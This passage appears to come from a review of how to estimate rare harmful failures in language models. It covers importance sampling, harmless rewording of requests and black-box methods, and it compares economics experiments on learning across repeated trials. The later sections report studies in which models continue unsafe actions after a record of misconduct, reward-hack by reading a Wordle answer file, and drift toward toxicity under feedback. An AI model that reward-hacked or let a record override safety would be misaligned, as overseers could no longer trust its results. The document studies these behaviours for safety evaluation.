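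With 500 to 1,000 samples per request, most estimates were close to those from the earlier counts of 10,000 answers. The claim that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples is based on this comparison, and the figure is the ratio of the two sample sizes. On the harmless questions designed to draw out flattery or made-up facts, importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, the rarer of the two.

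The comparison excludes every request that produced no failures in 10,000 answers, which leaves only 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. The results therefore support the method for p of roughly 1 in 10,000 and above, but provide little evidence about whether it works for much rarer failures, where it would be most useful.

Even for the remaining requests, the direct counts are only a rough check on importance sampling. A request with a p of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 answers. If it does, the estimate from the direct count will be at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high, and a correct estimate from importance sampling will look too low.

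### Failures that the variant rarely produces

The most serious problem occurs when the original model can fail in a way that the variant rarely does. Suppose the original model gives harmful information as plain instructions once in 100,000 attempts and as part of a story nine times in 100,000, so that p is 1 in 10,000. The variant gives plain instructions in half of its attempts but uses a story only once in 100,000.

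A test with 500 samples then has a 99.5% chance of containing no such story. In that case, its roughly 250 failures all have weights of about 2 × 10^-5, and the estimate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true value. The calculated standard error would be less than 5% of the estimate because the observed weights are so similar.

In the other 0.5% of tests, a story appears with a weight of 9, and the estimate is about 1.8%, which is 180 times too high. The estimate is unbiased because its average over all possible tests is still exactly p, but this gives little assurance that the result of a single test is close to p.

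The usual check on the weights, the effective sample size, would not reveal the problem. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals 250, the best possible result, when all 250 weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is far larger than the rest. Yang and colleagues warn that it can stay high even when the sample misses whole kinds of failure.

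A better check is to collect failures from another source, such as ordinary sampling or red teaming, and calculate their weights. If one of these failures has a much larger weight than the failures in the test, the variant probably produces too few answers of that kind. But this check can only expose kinds of failure that somebody has already found.

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events whose true probability they could calculate separately. Most of these events were a particular token appearing somewhere in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. The model computes a probability for that token at every step, so the researchers could work out its chance of appearing from ordinary samples, even if none contained it. They trained each variant of the model to make the event more likely while penalising it for departing from the original.

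For 50-token texts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, they considered events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. Their method needed about 1,100 samples to come within a factor of ten of the true value 95% of the time, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Their method used about 950 times less computing than ordinary sampling, even including the computing required to train the variant.

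The saving was much smaller for events that required three particular words in any order. It was a factor of 11 for the rarest of these events (a probability of about 4 in a million), but for the most common, training the variant took far more computing than it saved. A harmful answer can take far more forms than the six possible orders of three words, so the results for single tokens may be weak evidence of how well the method would measure harm.

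### Harmless rewording

Because the estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could compare many wordings of the same request. They asked another model, Grok-3, to rewrite each StrongREJECT request 25 times without trying to get around any safeguards. Grok-3 declined to rewrite four requests about biological dangers, which left 309.

The rewrites often changed the estimated p by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the riskiest rewrite. For another, the estimate rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1 in 5,000 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B.

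The lowest of these estimates are unreliable if taken literally. A figure of 5 in a trillion from a few hundred samples means that the original would almost never write the failures seen in the variant. The original may be far more likely to fail in some way that did not appear in the sample.

The high estimates are easier to check. For 100 of the requests, the researchers sampled 100 ordinary answers to the original wording and 100 to the rewrite with the highest estimate. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one failure.

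| Model | Original wording | Riskiest rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, sampling 100 answers to a badly chosen wording therefore revealed nearly as many vulnerable requests as sampling 10,000 answers to the original wording, which produced failures on 74% of the full set.

The table applies to someone who knows which rewrite is riskiest, which an ordinary user wouldn't. Finding it took about 500 sampled answers for each of the 25 versions. Some rewrites also softened the request. For example, one rewrite of a customer's request for help disputing a card payment dropped the admission that the aim was to trick the shop. Part of the change in p may therefore reflect a milder request, although Angell and colleagues judged the rewrites generally equivalent in meaning.

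### Predicting the risk of unseen queries

The 309 requests with 25 rewrites each gave 7,725 queries. Angell and colleagues used a random 30% of these to predict the risk in the other 70%, which represented queries after release. They estimated the chance that at least one of n new queries would have a p above a chosen threshold. If F is the share of queries with a p at or below the threshold, and the new queries are independent random draws, this chance is 1 − F^n, by the same reasoning as for any failure in n attempts. The predictions closely matched the results for the other 70%.

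The paper describes the split as random over all 7,725 queries and does not mention keeping rewrites of the same request together. The chance that all 25 rewrites of a given request landed in the 70% is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every request had rewrites on both sides of the split. This made the test easier. It shows that the method can predict the risk from new wordings of familiar requests, but does not establish whether it can predict the risk from new requests. A stricter test would put all the rewrites of a request on the same side.

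The risks in the 70% were estimates from importance sampling. If the variant missed a kind of failure in both parts, the prediction and the result would both be too low and still agree.

Unlike extreme-value forecasting, this calculation does not extend the trend beyond the worst tested query, so if no tested query exceeds the threshold, the predicted risk is zero for any number of new queries. Angell and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using their estimates of p in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, which mostly relied on the probability of a fixed sentence.

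### Errors by the judge

Importance sampling and direct counting both rely on a judge, but a single false alarm can distort an importance sampling estimate more. In the example with p = 1 in 10,000, the original model gives a safe answer almost every time and the variant does so half the time, so safe answers have an average weight of about 2. If the judge wrongly flags one typical safe answer among the 500, the error adds 2/500, or 0.4%, to the estimate, which is 40 times the true p.

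As with direct counts, a person can find such errors by reading the flagged answers, in this case starting with those that have the largest weights and stopping when the remaining weights are too small to affect the result. This check does not catch harmful answers that the judge fails to recognise. Angell and colleagues point out that a sufficiently capable model might cause harm in ways that a judge would miss.

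### Rare inputs

An earlier paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), estimated the share of inputs that would make a model choose a particular token. It used greedy decoding, so each input always led to the same next token. The share of inputs corresponds to a single-attempt rate over a population of prompts, not to the p of one prompt.

They used three tiny models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial input, such as strings of random English words. For each combination of model and input type, they ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true rates, and picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

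The importance sampling methods favoured inputs that made the target token more likely, then used weights to correct for this. The other methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal values and extended it to rare cases. One of them split the values recorded for each input into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which gave n² combinations from n inputs. This assumes that the two parts vary independently. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling.

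Wu and Hilton nevertheless remained interested in the second approach, because importance sampling can give a positive estimate only if it finds an input that causes the output. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because all codes are about equally likely.

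Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens in these experiments, and the accuracy score Wu and Hilton used is undefined at zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester would not know those rates. Their score accepts zeros and lets the user decide how heavily to penalise underestimates. Which method did best in their experiments depended on that penalty. When underestimates counted much more than overestimates, the method that recombines internal values could score best because it tended to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer overestimates to underestimates.

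### Testing without the model's weights

Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires the model's weights (its internal parameters), both to make the variant and to calculate the probabilities. Outside researchers can therefore use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial ones.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a method from statistical physics that works from the model's answers alone. It needs a score for how close an answer is to the rare behaviour:

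1. Take an existing answer, cut it at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. Accept or reject the new version by a random rule that favours higher scores. After a rejection, keep the old version.
3. Repeat this many times with weaker and stronger preferences for high scores, then reweight all the collected answers to cancel the preference.

The successive versions form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each step depends only on the one before. In the long run, an answer x appears in proportion to P(x) × e^(s × score), where s is the strength of the preference. Because the tester chose s, they can undo the preference by reweighting the answers, without knowing P(x).

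Dorman and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and measured how often it wrote text that was hard to read. With about as many generated tokens as ordinary sampling, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude lower. Many of the extreme texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times rather than sophisticated prose. Doubling the length of the chains changed some of the lowest probability estimates by almost their full value, so the researchers consider only the order of magnitude of those estimates likely to be right.

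Dorman and colleagues did not test harmful answers, which would be harder. Readability changes gradually, so the chain can move towards difficult text in small steps. If a judge gives every refusal a zero, the chain cannot tell which refusals are closer to a harmful answer, and Dorman and colleagues say that a tester would need a smoother score that tracks the behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran the method on their token events with somewhat more computing than their own method used. It was accurate for moderately rare events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. They were comparing it with their own method, but the result fits how the chain works, since small changes to one answer may never lead to a very different kind of failure.

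In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) study commercial models by varying the prompt instead. They turn random numbers into prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. They multiply the shares kept at each stage to get the final probability, so keeping a tenth at each of four stages would give 1 in 10,000. With as few as 200 queries, they estimated how often such prompts made models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write excessively long answers. These probabilities depend on how they constructed the prompts, and they caution against reading them as rates in real use.

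## Experiments in economics that let people repeat a task and learn

People remember their last attempt and may do better or worse because of it, unlike a model that starts every attempt afresh. Experimenters therefore have to decide which attempt to study, and economists and psychologists have mostly made different choices from each other.

*Experimental practices in economics* (Hertwig and Ortmann, 2001) compares how economists and psychologists run experiments. Economists usually run repeated trials because participants need time to get used to an odd situation and, in games, to learn how their choices interact with other people's. Psychologists who study judgement and decisions more often run snapshot studies, with one attempt per participant. Both practices have exceptions; for example, economists usually run games about trust and sharing only once.

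Hertwig and Ortmann recommend stationary replication, in which participants repeat the same task and, if the task is a game, meet new partners in every round. Keeping the same partners would change the game, because a generous first move could then be an investment in later rounds.

Economists prefer to let people repeat a task partly because many of their theories describe an equilibrium, a state in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. They expect people to reach it gradually, so they pay most attention to the last rounds and rarely reject a theory because of the first. Many psychological theories do not specify whether they describe first impressions or settled habits, so the experimenter chooses which to test.

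### Whether a first try should count

Hertwig and Ortmann quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who asked in 1994 how much attention inexperienced people in an unfamiliar situation deserve. He argued that if their behaviour changes as they gain experience with it, the experimenter has probably triggered a habit suited to a real situation that only superficially resembles the experiment. For example, someone who angrily turns down a stingy offer from an anonymous stranger may be following a rule that works well with neighbours.

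The economist Richard Thaler had taken the opposite view in 1987, arguing that people get too few trials at their major decisions to become experienced in Binmore's sense. Most people buy a house only a few times, and the first purchase matters as much as any later one. Hertwig and Ortmann answer that real novices can ask for advice, start with a small step or avoid a firm commitment, which laboratory participants usually can't. This is a fair criticism of snapshot studies, but it doesn't show that behavior in the twentieth laboratory trial is a good guide to decisions people make only a few times.

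Daniel Zizzo, an economist who commented on the paper, would use stationary replication only where people outside the laboratory face the same task many times, at short intervals and with clear feedback. He also doubted that practice removes every error. He had given participants 150 rounds of practice on the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone, and they still made it about 37% of the time on average.

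### Base rates, with and without feedback

Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 2% chance of being ill, because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. People who neglect the base rate (here, the rarity of the disease) give a far higher figure.

Hertwig and Ortmann examined 106 studies of how people use base rates, published in psychology journals from 1973 onwards. Only 11 gave participants feedback after each trial. Only one of the 36 studies that used the best-known word problems or variants of them gave such feedback.

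Only four of the 11 experiments compared feedback with no feedback. In one, participants looked at 50 photographs of young men and guessed each man's opinion on an issue such as legalising marijuana. Without feedback, they guessed that about half were in favour. With feedback, they guessed that 70% were in favour when the true share was 80%, and 30% when it was 20%. Because the feedback also revealed the base rate, the result does not show that people would use a base rate stated in words.

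In another of the four, participants read personality sketches and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer or a lawyer. Among those who practised without feedback, 50% of the average estimates differed significantly from the correct answer, compared with 13% among those who got feedback. The improvement did not carry over to a new problem about divorce, although that problem may have been too easy to reveal a difference.

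Hertwig and Ortmann describe an experiment by Harrison (1994) that used two urns of six balls each. Urn A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and urn B held three of each. Participants knew how likely the experimenter was to use each urn. They saw a sample of six balls and had to name the urn it came from.

A sample of four Ns and two Gs exactly matches the contents of urn A, and draws with replacement produce it about 1.4 times as often from A as from B. But if the experimenter uses urn A only one time in three, B is still the better answer, with a probability of about 59%. Choosing by resemblance alone is called the representativeness heuristic.

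Participants judged 20 samples in two blocks of ten and were told the correct urn after each one. Among participants with fixed pay, the heuristic strongly influenced the first ten decisions but had no noticeable influence on the second ten. Harrison found little or no sign of it, even in the first ten, among participants paid by performance. A fixed-pay study without repeated trials would have reported a strong bias that ten trials of practice, or performance-based pay, could remove.

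Grether (1980) had earlier found that the bias persisted, but he counted participants as experienced if they had already seen the same combination of sample and odds. Harrison required ten decisions with feedback. Feedback in this task is also noisy. In the example above, the best answer is wrong 41% of the time, so a participant could easily draw the wrong lesson from one or two trials.

### Preference reversals and forced losses

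Another well-known inconsistency is preference reversal. The P bet offers a high chance of a small prize, and the $ bet offers a low chance of a large one. Many people choose the P bet when offered both but put a higher price on the $ bet.

Chu and Chu (1990) reported that three transactions were enough to eliminate these reversals. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) point out in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that Chu and Chu compelled participants with inconsistent answers to make a cycle of losing trades. Suppose a participant prefers the P bet but values it at £4 and the $ bet at £6. The experimenter sells her the $ bet for £6, exchanges it for the P bet, which she prefers, and buys the P bet back for £4. She ends up with no bet and £2 less than she started with.

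People quickly learn to avoid such losses, and Chu and Chu's participants also avoided them with new pairs of bets. In a later experiment by Cherry and Shogren, hypothetical examples of the trap had similar effects without real losses. But Loomes and colleagues argue that ordinary buyers and sellers rarely meet such traps except in confidence tricks. The three transactions therefore show how fast people respond to an obvious penalty, but provide little evidence about what people learn from ordinary trading.

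Loomes and colleagues ran repeated markets without forced trades, studying both preference reversals and people's tendency to demand much more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. This gap between selling and buying prices shrank with repetition, but preference reversals did not fade in the same way. Testing only one of these anomalies could have led to the wrong general conclusion about market experience.

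### Repetition without feedback

Harrison's participants had more practice and feedback by the second block, so his result can't show which of the two helped. Experiments on the Allais paradox separate the effects of practice and feedback. In one version of the paradox, people prefer a certain £3,000 to an 80% chance of £4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. The second pair divides both chances in the first by four, which should not change anyone's preference under expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk.

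According to *Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2019), Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) found that violations of this kind became less common when participants repeated the choices with feedback, but not when they repeated them without it.

Repetition can change behaviour even without feedback. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024) asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 sets of lotteries, five times each, without feedback. By the last round, participants decided faster, and 40% made choices fully consistent with expected utility theory, nearly twice the share in the first round. Those who became consistent scored higher on tests of cognitive ability than those who never did.

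The two results need not conflict. Repetition alone may be enough to reduce careless choices, while a stable preference for certainty may change only when people see how their gambles turn out. But Dohmen and Gerasimou also found fewer violations of the principle that people break in the Allais paradox, so it is unclear which violations repetition alone can reduce.

### Do people discover what they want?

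In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis to explain why anomalies fade. It holds that people have stable and consistent preferences but do not fully know them at first. They "acquire an understanding of what they want through a process of reflection and practice". On this view, early anomalies are mistakes, and choices in late trials reveal what a person really prefers.

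In a market for sports cards, List (2003) found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the people with the most trading experience. The study compared different people, so trading may have removed the gap, or people without it may have been more likely to become keen traders. List (2002) found that even professional card dealers could value a better offer below a worse one, a "more is less" error that their long experience had evidently not removed.

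Loomes and colleagues work out what people could learn from a market under the hypothesis. They assume that people correct only mistakes that have cost them something. Suppose a mug is worth £4 to a bidder who offers £7. If the market price is £6, she buys the mug, loses £2 and has a reason to bid less next time. If she had offered £5, she would still have overbid, but she would not have bought the mug and would have learned nothing. Under this assumption, many rounds would correct the bids close to the price, but other bids could still be wrong.

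A rival explanation is that people with vague preferences adjust their bids towards earlier prices, even when those prices carry no information about what the object is worth to them. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden call this shaping, and it can make an anomaly such as the gap between buying and selling prices appear to fade. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the price is usually above the typical bid. If bidders move towards that price, bids rise. In the matching auction for sellers, the price is below what the typical seller asks, so asking prices fall if sellers do the same. The gap then closes even though nobody has learned more about their own preferences.

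Knetsch, Tang and Thaler (2001) changed the price rule in repeated auctions to test whether people were discovering stable preferences. When ten people took part in repeated second-price auctions for coffee mugs, buyers' offers rose and sellers' demands fell. When the ninth-ranked bid set the price instead, offers fell and demands rose. The trends reversed even though the mugs and the number of bidders were the same, which is hard to explain if people were discovering stable preferences.

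*Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?* (Tufano, 2008) provides a cleaner test. Tufano randomly divided 200 participants into 32 small markets and offered them money to drink 60 ml of an unpleasant mixture of vinegar and Lucozade, a soft drink. Everyone tasted a sample first. Each market ran for six periods, and the participant with the median asking price set the market price. Under the discovered preference hypothesis, the average asking price should have stayed similar from market to market, because a stranger's dislike of vinegar is no reason to change one's own price.

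In the first period, differences between markets accounted for 17% of the variation in demands, about what random grouping alone would produce. By the sixth, they accounted for 57%. Demands had become more similar within each market and more different between markets. Someone watching a single market would have seen prices settle and might have concluded that its members had learned what the drink was worth to them. Another experiment that Tufano cites found no significant effect of this kind, so shaping may depend on the good and the type of auction.

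Settled choices are also weak evidence of learning because people can settle while still undervaluing options they haven't tried. Delaney and colleagues built an artificial shop in which 646 online participants bought fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Each fruit had a fixed monetary value, which buyers could only roughly guess until they tried it. They changed their minds mostly in the early rounds and then settled, yet many never tried some fruits that were worth more than they thought, especially rare ones. Buyers corrected high guesses by trying the fruit, but low guesses discouraged them from trying it, so the remaining errors were increasingly underestimates.

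Repeating a market reduces some anomalies and leaves others in place. It can also add a new one, in which people become attached to whatever price came first. Their behaviour is more stable in later rounds than in early ones, but it isn't always closer to their true preferences.

### Why cooperation declines

The public-goods game has produced the longest dispute about what repetition reveals. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022) used a version in which four players each receive 20 units of money and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. A player who contributes one unit therefore gets 0.4 back, whatever the others do. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 units, but any one of them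 would earn more by contributing nothing.

Players typically contribute about half of their money in the first round and less in later ones. One explanation is that they are conditional cooperators, who give willingly if others do and cut back when others give less than they expected. The other is that they are confused at first and gradually learn that contributing costs them money. Most experiments show players both their own earnings and the others' contributions, so either explanation fits the decline.

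Burton-Chellew and Guérin separated the two kinds of feedback. They put 616 participants into 154 groups that stayed together for nine rounds.

| Feedback after each round | Number of groups | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | About 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' contributions only | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings only | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
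| Both | 40 | About 3.4 | 65% |

The comparison between the second and fourth rows is the most informative. A player who understands the rules can calculate her earnings from the contributions, so showing her the earnings gives her no new information. Yet contributions fell significantly faster when players saw their earnings. This fits the confusion explanation well, although seeing earnings might also turn a player's attention to money without correcting any mistake.

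Before the main game, all participants played one round with computers that chose at random. 82% contributed, even though contributing could not benefit anyone. After the main game, only 25% correctly answered that a player's most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others do. When asked about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible for themselves and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes.

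The evidence against disappointment is weaker than the evidence for learning. Contributions fell faster, by about 0.9 points a round, among players who saw only the others' contributions than among those who saw nothing. The difference was not statistically significant, but its confidence interval extends to about two points, so disappointment could still account for a good part of the decline.

Supporters of conditional cooperation rely largely on the strategy method, in which players state in advance how much they would give for each possible contribution by the others. Many say they would give more if the others gave more. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) objects that these answers may reflect confusion rather than a wish to cooperate, because a selfish player who wrongly believes that the most profitable contribution depends on what the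 others give would answer in the same way.

If players contribute because they are confused, explaining the game should reduce contributions. Granulo, Kerschreiter and Kocher (2023) tested this in *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games*. They told some players which strategies would earn the most for the individual and for the group, and found no statistically significant effect on contributions or stated preferences. They conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain the usual pattern of contributions. One reason learning from earnings could work where instruction does not is that players may hear an explanation without absorbing it.

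In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) required participants to answer a quiz about the incentives correctly before starting. By their own measure, only 2.5% of participants in one study and 4% in the other still misunderstood the game.

In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) replied that 74% of participants in the second study still got a question from an earlier experiment wrong. The question was whether the most profitable contribution depends on what the others give. Wang and colleagues had instead asked how much to contribute for the highest personal profit if the others gave 30 units. Someone who understands the game should get both right, but a person could answer Wang and colleagues' question correctly and still believe that her choice influences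 the others within the round.

Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) added in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* that the experiment had no comparison group that received the shorter instructions used in earlier studies, and that participants gave substantial amounts even to computers. Wang and colleagues answered in both *Reply to Strømland et al* and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation.

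Good instructions may well reduce confusion, but fairness is a poor explanation for giving money to a computer. The experiments support the view that learning explains a large part of the decline in contributions, though they don't rule out conditional cooperation. The two explanations lead to different interpretations of the rounds. If players are learning the payoffs, the last rounds best reflect what they want, whereas if they are disappointed cooperators, the first round reflects their willingness to cooperate and the last reflects their reaction to other people.

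### When repetition spoils the test

Repetition can make theories about a single encounter harder to test. *Theory-testing experiments in the economics laboratory* (Gillies and Rigdon, 2001) uses the trust game as an example. The first player can send money to the second, the experimenter increases the amount, and the second player decides how much to return. If both are selfish and meet only once, the second will return nothing, so the first should send nothing.

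If the same two people may meet again, even selfish players can gain from building a reputation. Experimenters therefore can't tell from cooperation alone whether it comes from selfishness or real trust.

Stationary replication prevents players from building reputations, but they can still learn. After ten rounds with ten different partners, a player has a good idea of how many people in the room return money, which she lacked in the first round, and she may send some because doing so is profitable on average. Gillies and Rigdon conclude that a single round is often the fairest test of the standard theory.

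Hertwig and Ortmann accept this point about learning and suggest withholding all results until after the last round. Participants can then get used to the task without finding out about one another. They admit that repetition without feedback can also change behaviour, so withholding results only reduces the problem.

### Learning from too few trials

Feedback can even make people's beliefs less accurate when the important event is rare. Psychologists distinguish decisions from description, where people read the odds, from decisions from experience, where they learn the odds by trying. If an event happens 10% of the time, about 48% (0.9^7) of people who learn from seven independent draws will never see it, and could reasonably act as if it did not exist.

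Suppose a gamble has a 90% chance of winning £10 and a 10% chance of losing £100. It loses £1 on average, but after seven draws without a loss it looks like an easy way to make money. Someone who has only read the odds would judge the gamble more accurately than someone who has seen those seven draws. It takes 44 draws to bring the chance of never seeing a loss below 1%.

People who see the loss at all in seven draws see it in at least 14% of them, so they tend to overestimate its probability. If they then give up the gamble, they never correct the estimate, just as the buyers in Delaney's shop never corrected a low opinion of a fruit they hadn't tried. A statistician who saw no loss in seven draws would conclude only that the chance of a loss is probably below about 35%.

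### Designing an experiment that can tell these effects apart

An experimenter can separate the effects of repetition and feedback by giving two groups the same number of trials and showing results to only one of them. In the public-goods experiment, contributions fell by about one point a round even without feedback, so comparing only the first and last rounds of the players who saw their earnings would overstate the effect of feedback.

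Experiments need a similar comparison for partners, in which one set of players meets new partners every round and another keeps the same ones. The difference between the two sets shows how much people do to build a reputation. Burton-Chellew and Guérin kept their groups together, so some early generosity in their data may have been strategic.

First-round and last-round results should also appear separately. Players who saw only their earnings contributed 49% at the start and 18% at the end. An average over all nine rounds would hide this decline, which the two theories explain differently.

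Hertwig and Ortmann propose a "do-it-both-ways" rule for cases where earlier evidence is missing or mixed. Researchers would run the experiment with and without repetition and treat the difference as a result. This costs more, and the result may not carry over to other tasks, as the contrast between preference reversals and buying prices suggests. Weber, another commentator on their paper, would use repeated trials to study situations in which people get feedback and single trials to study those in which they don't.

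Stationary replication is a poor comparison for repeated tests of a language model because the participant learns while the task stays the same. In fresh attempts on a model, neither the task nor the model changes. Economists may discard early rounds as practice, but discarding a model's first hundred answers would only waste data. A steady trend across fresh attempts would suggest that someone had changed the model, its settings or the judge.

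The formula for the chance of at least one failure in k attempts also depends on this difference. Suppose a person has a 40% chance of a mistake on the first trial, and practice halves that chance after each trial. The chance of at least one mistake in ten trials is about 61%. For a model whose chance of a mistake stays at 40%, it is over 99%.

The economists' results apply more directly to the people who use a model than to the model itself. A user may trust a model too much after seven good answers, or learn from seven refusals how to phrase a request so that the model complies. The results could also apply to a model that learns within a long conversation or keeps a memory between runs.

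## Experiments in which earlier attempts change later ones

The chance of failure can change from one attempt to the next if a model reads its own earlier answers, an agent keeps notes, or a person rewords a request after a refusal.

Let h_t be the probability that attempt t fails, given that no earlier attempt has failed. The chance that k attempts all stay clean is the product of their (1 − h_t) terms, so

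chance of any failure in k attempts = 1 − (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_k)

If every h_t equals p, this is the formula for fresh attempts. The table compares three systems over 20 attempts, each with a 2% failure rate on the first attempt.

| Change in h_t after each attempt | h_t on the 20th attempt | Chance of any failure in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | About 4 in 100 million | 4% |
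| Stays the same | 2% | 33% |
| Rises by one percentage point | 21% | 92% |

A single-attempt test gives 2% for all three systems, and adding more prompts doesn't help distinguish them. About 25 full runs of each system, with 20 attempts per run, would usually be enough.

h_t can fall because a system is learning to be safer, or because the riskier prompts fail early and drop out, as in the earlier Beta example. To show that experience caused a change, an experimenter needs a comparison system that faces the same tasks without that experience.

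### A record of unsafe actions

*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) tested whether a record of past misconduct leads a model to continue it. The benchmark has 100 hand-written scenarios in ten fields, including healthcare and finance. Each scenario lists three past actions and offers four next steps, two safe and two unsafe. In one scenario, a student has bought a leaked exam paper and can report it or keep using it.

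Given three unsafe past actions and a neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never chose an unsafe step. When one added sentence told them to stay consistent with past behaviour, they chose an unsafe step in 91% to 98% of scenarios. The added sentence had little effect when the three past actions were safe, with all 17 models tested choosing an unsafe step at most 8% of the time.

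The number of unsafe actions needed varied between models. With the added sentence, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 4% to 100% after one unsafe action. Sonnet 4.6 reached 44% after one and 98% after two. GPT-5.5 stayed at 3% or below after one and reached 76% after two, although the paper's abstract says it took three.

Some models chose unsafe steps without the added sentence. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 76% of scenarios and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 48%. The record may have caused this, but the experiment did not combine the neutral instruction with a safe record, so we can't tell how often these models would have chosen unsafe steps after a safe record. Gemini's rate fell from 76% to 47% when Rodríguez Salgado changed the order of the options.

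The exact percentages may not be very stable. With three unsafe actions and the added sentence, Opus 4.7 chose an unsafe step in 91% of scenarios in the main test but only about 70% in the test that varied the number of unsafe actions. Each figure comes from one greedy answer per scenario, with extended reasoning switched off.

Rodríguez Salgado wrote the past actions, so the experiment measures how a record given to a model affects it, not how its own earlier choices do. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of a model's own choices in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*. They had models play ten consecutive games of Wordle, a word-guessing game, with full memory of the earlier games. The models could also browse files, one of which contained the answer. Reading that file counted as reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route that defeats the purpose of the task.

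Three models each played 20 such sequences. The first hack often came only after several games, and a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again. Roth and colleagues describe the hacking as "emergent" and "addictive", but there are simpler explanations for both results.

The first hack can come late in a sequence even if the model does not change. If the chance of a hack were a constant 20% per game, about half of all sequences would have none in the first three games. First hacks that tend to come later than a constant chance predicts would be evidence of change. The model may have kept hacking only because it now knew where the file was. Revealing the file's location at the start of a fresh sequence would help separate the effect of that knowledge from a greater willingness to cheat.

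Repeated hacking affects the number of failures in a run. It does not affect the chance of at least one failure, because h_t covers only attempts made before the first failure. If h_t is always 2%, a system that is unaffected by its failures averages 0.4 failures in 20 attempts. If the first failure raises the chance of each later one to 90%, the average is about 3.4. The chance of at least one failure in 20 attempts is 33% in both cases, so testers who stop a run at the first failure would miss this difference.

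### Pursuing a goal through feedback

A model can also drift into breaking rules while it improves its work in response to feedback. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines in-context reward hacking as occurring when a run so far is more helpful by the user's stated goal, but less safe, than its first step. The weights do not change during the run, so any drift comes from what the model has read and done in it.

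In one experiment, models repeatedly rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement, and an automatic scorer rated the toxicity of each version. Toxicity tended to rise over the rewrites in 55% of runs for GPT-3.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-72B, 76% for GPT-4 and 85% for Llama-3.1-405B. Random fluctuation alone would produce a rise in about half of the runs. The GPT-3.5 result is close to that baseline, though its average trend was statistically significant.

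In the other experiment, agents carried out tasks with simulated tools, and GPT-4 judged whether they had behaved unsafely. It judged behaviour unsafe in 22% of cases for GPT-4 and Qwen, 32% for GPT-3.5 and 33% for Llama. These rates don't show how much of the unsafe behaviour came from feedback. Measuring that would require running the same tasks without feedback.

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model lists safety constraints before it starts and then selects among several candidate actions. For GPT-4, this lowered the share of runs with rising toxicity from 76% to 37% and the rate of unsafe behaviour with tools from 22% to 7%.

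Wrong feedback can have a similar effect when models write code. *COBALT* (2026) gave models faulty test results for their code and let them revise it. Recent models still produced many in-context reward hacks, even though they could not alter the tests.

### Learning to be safe from one-bit warnings

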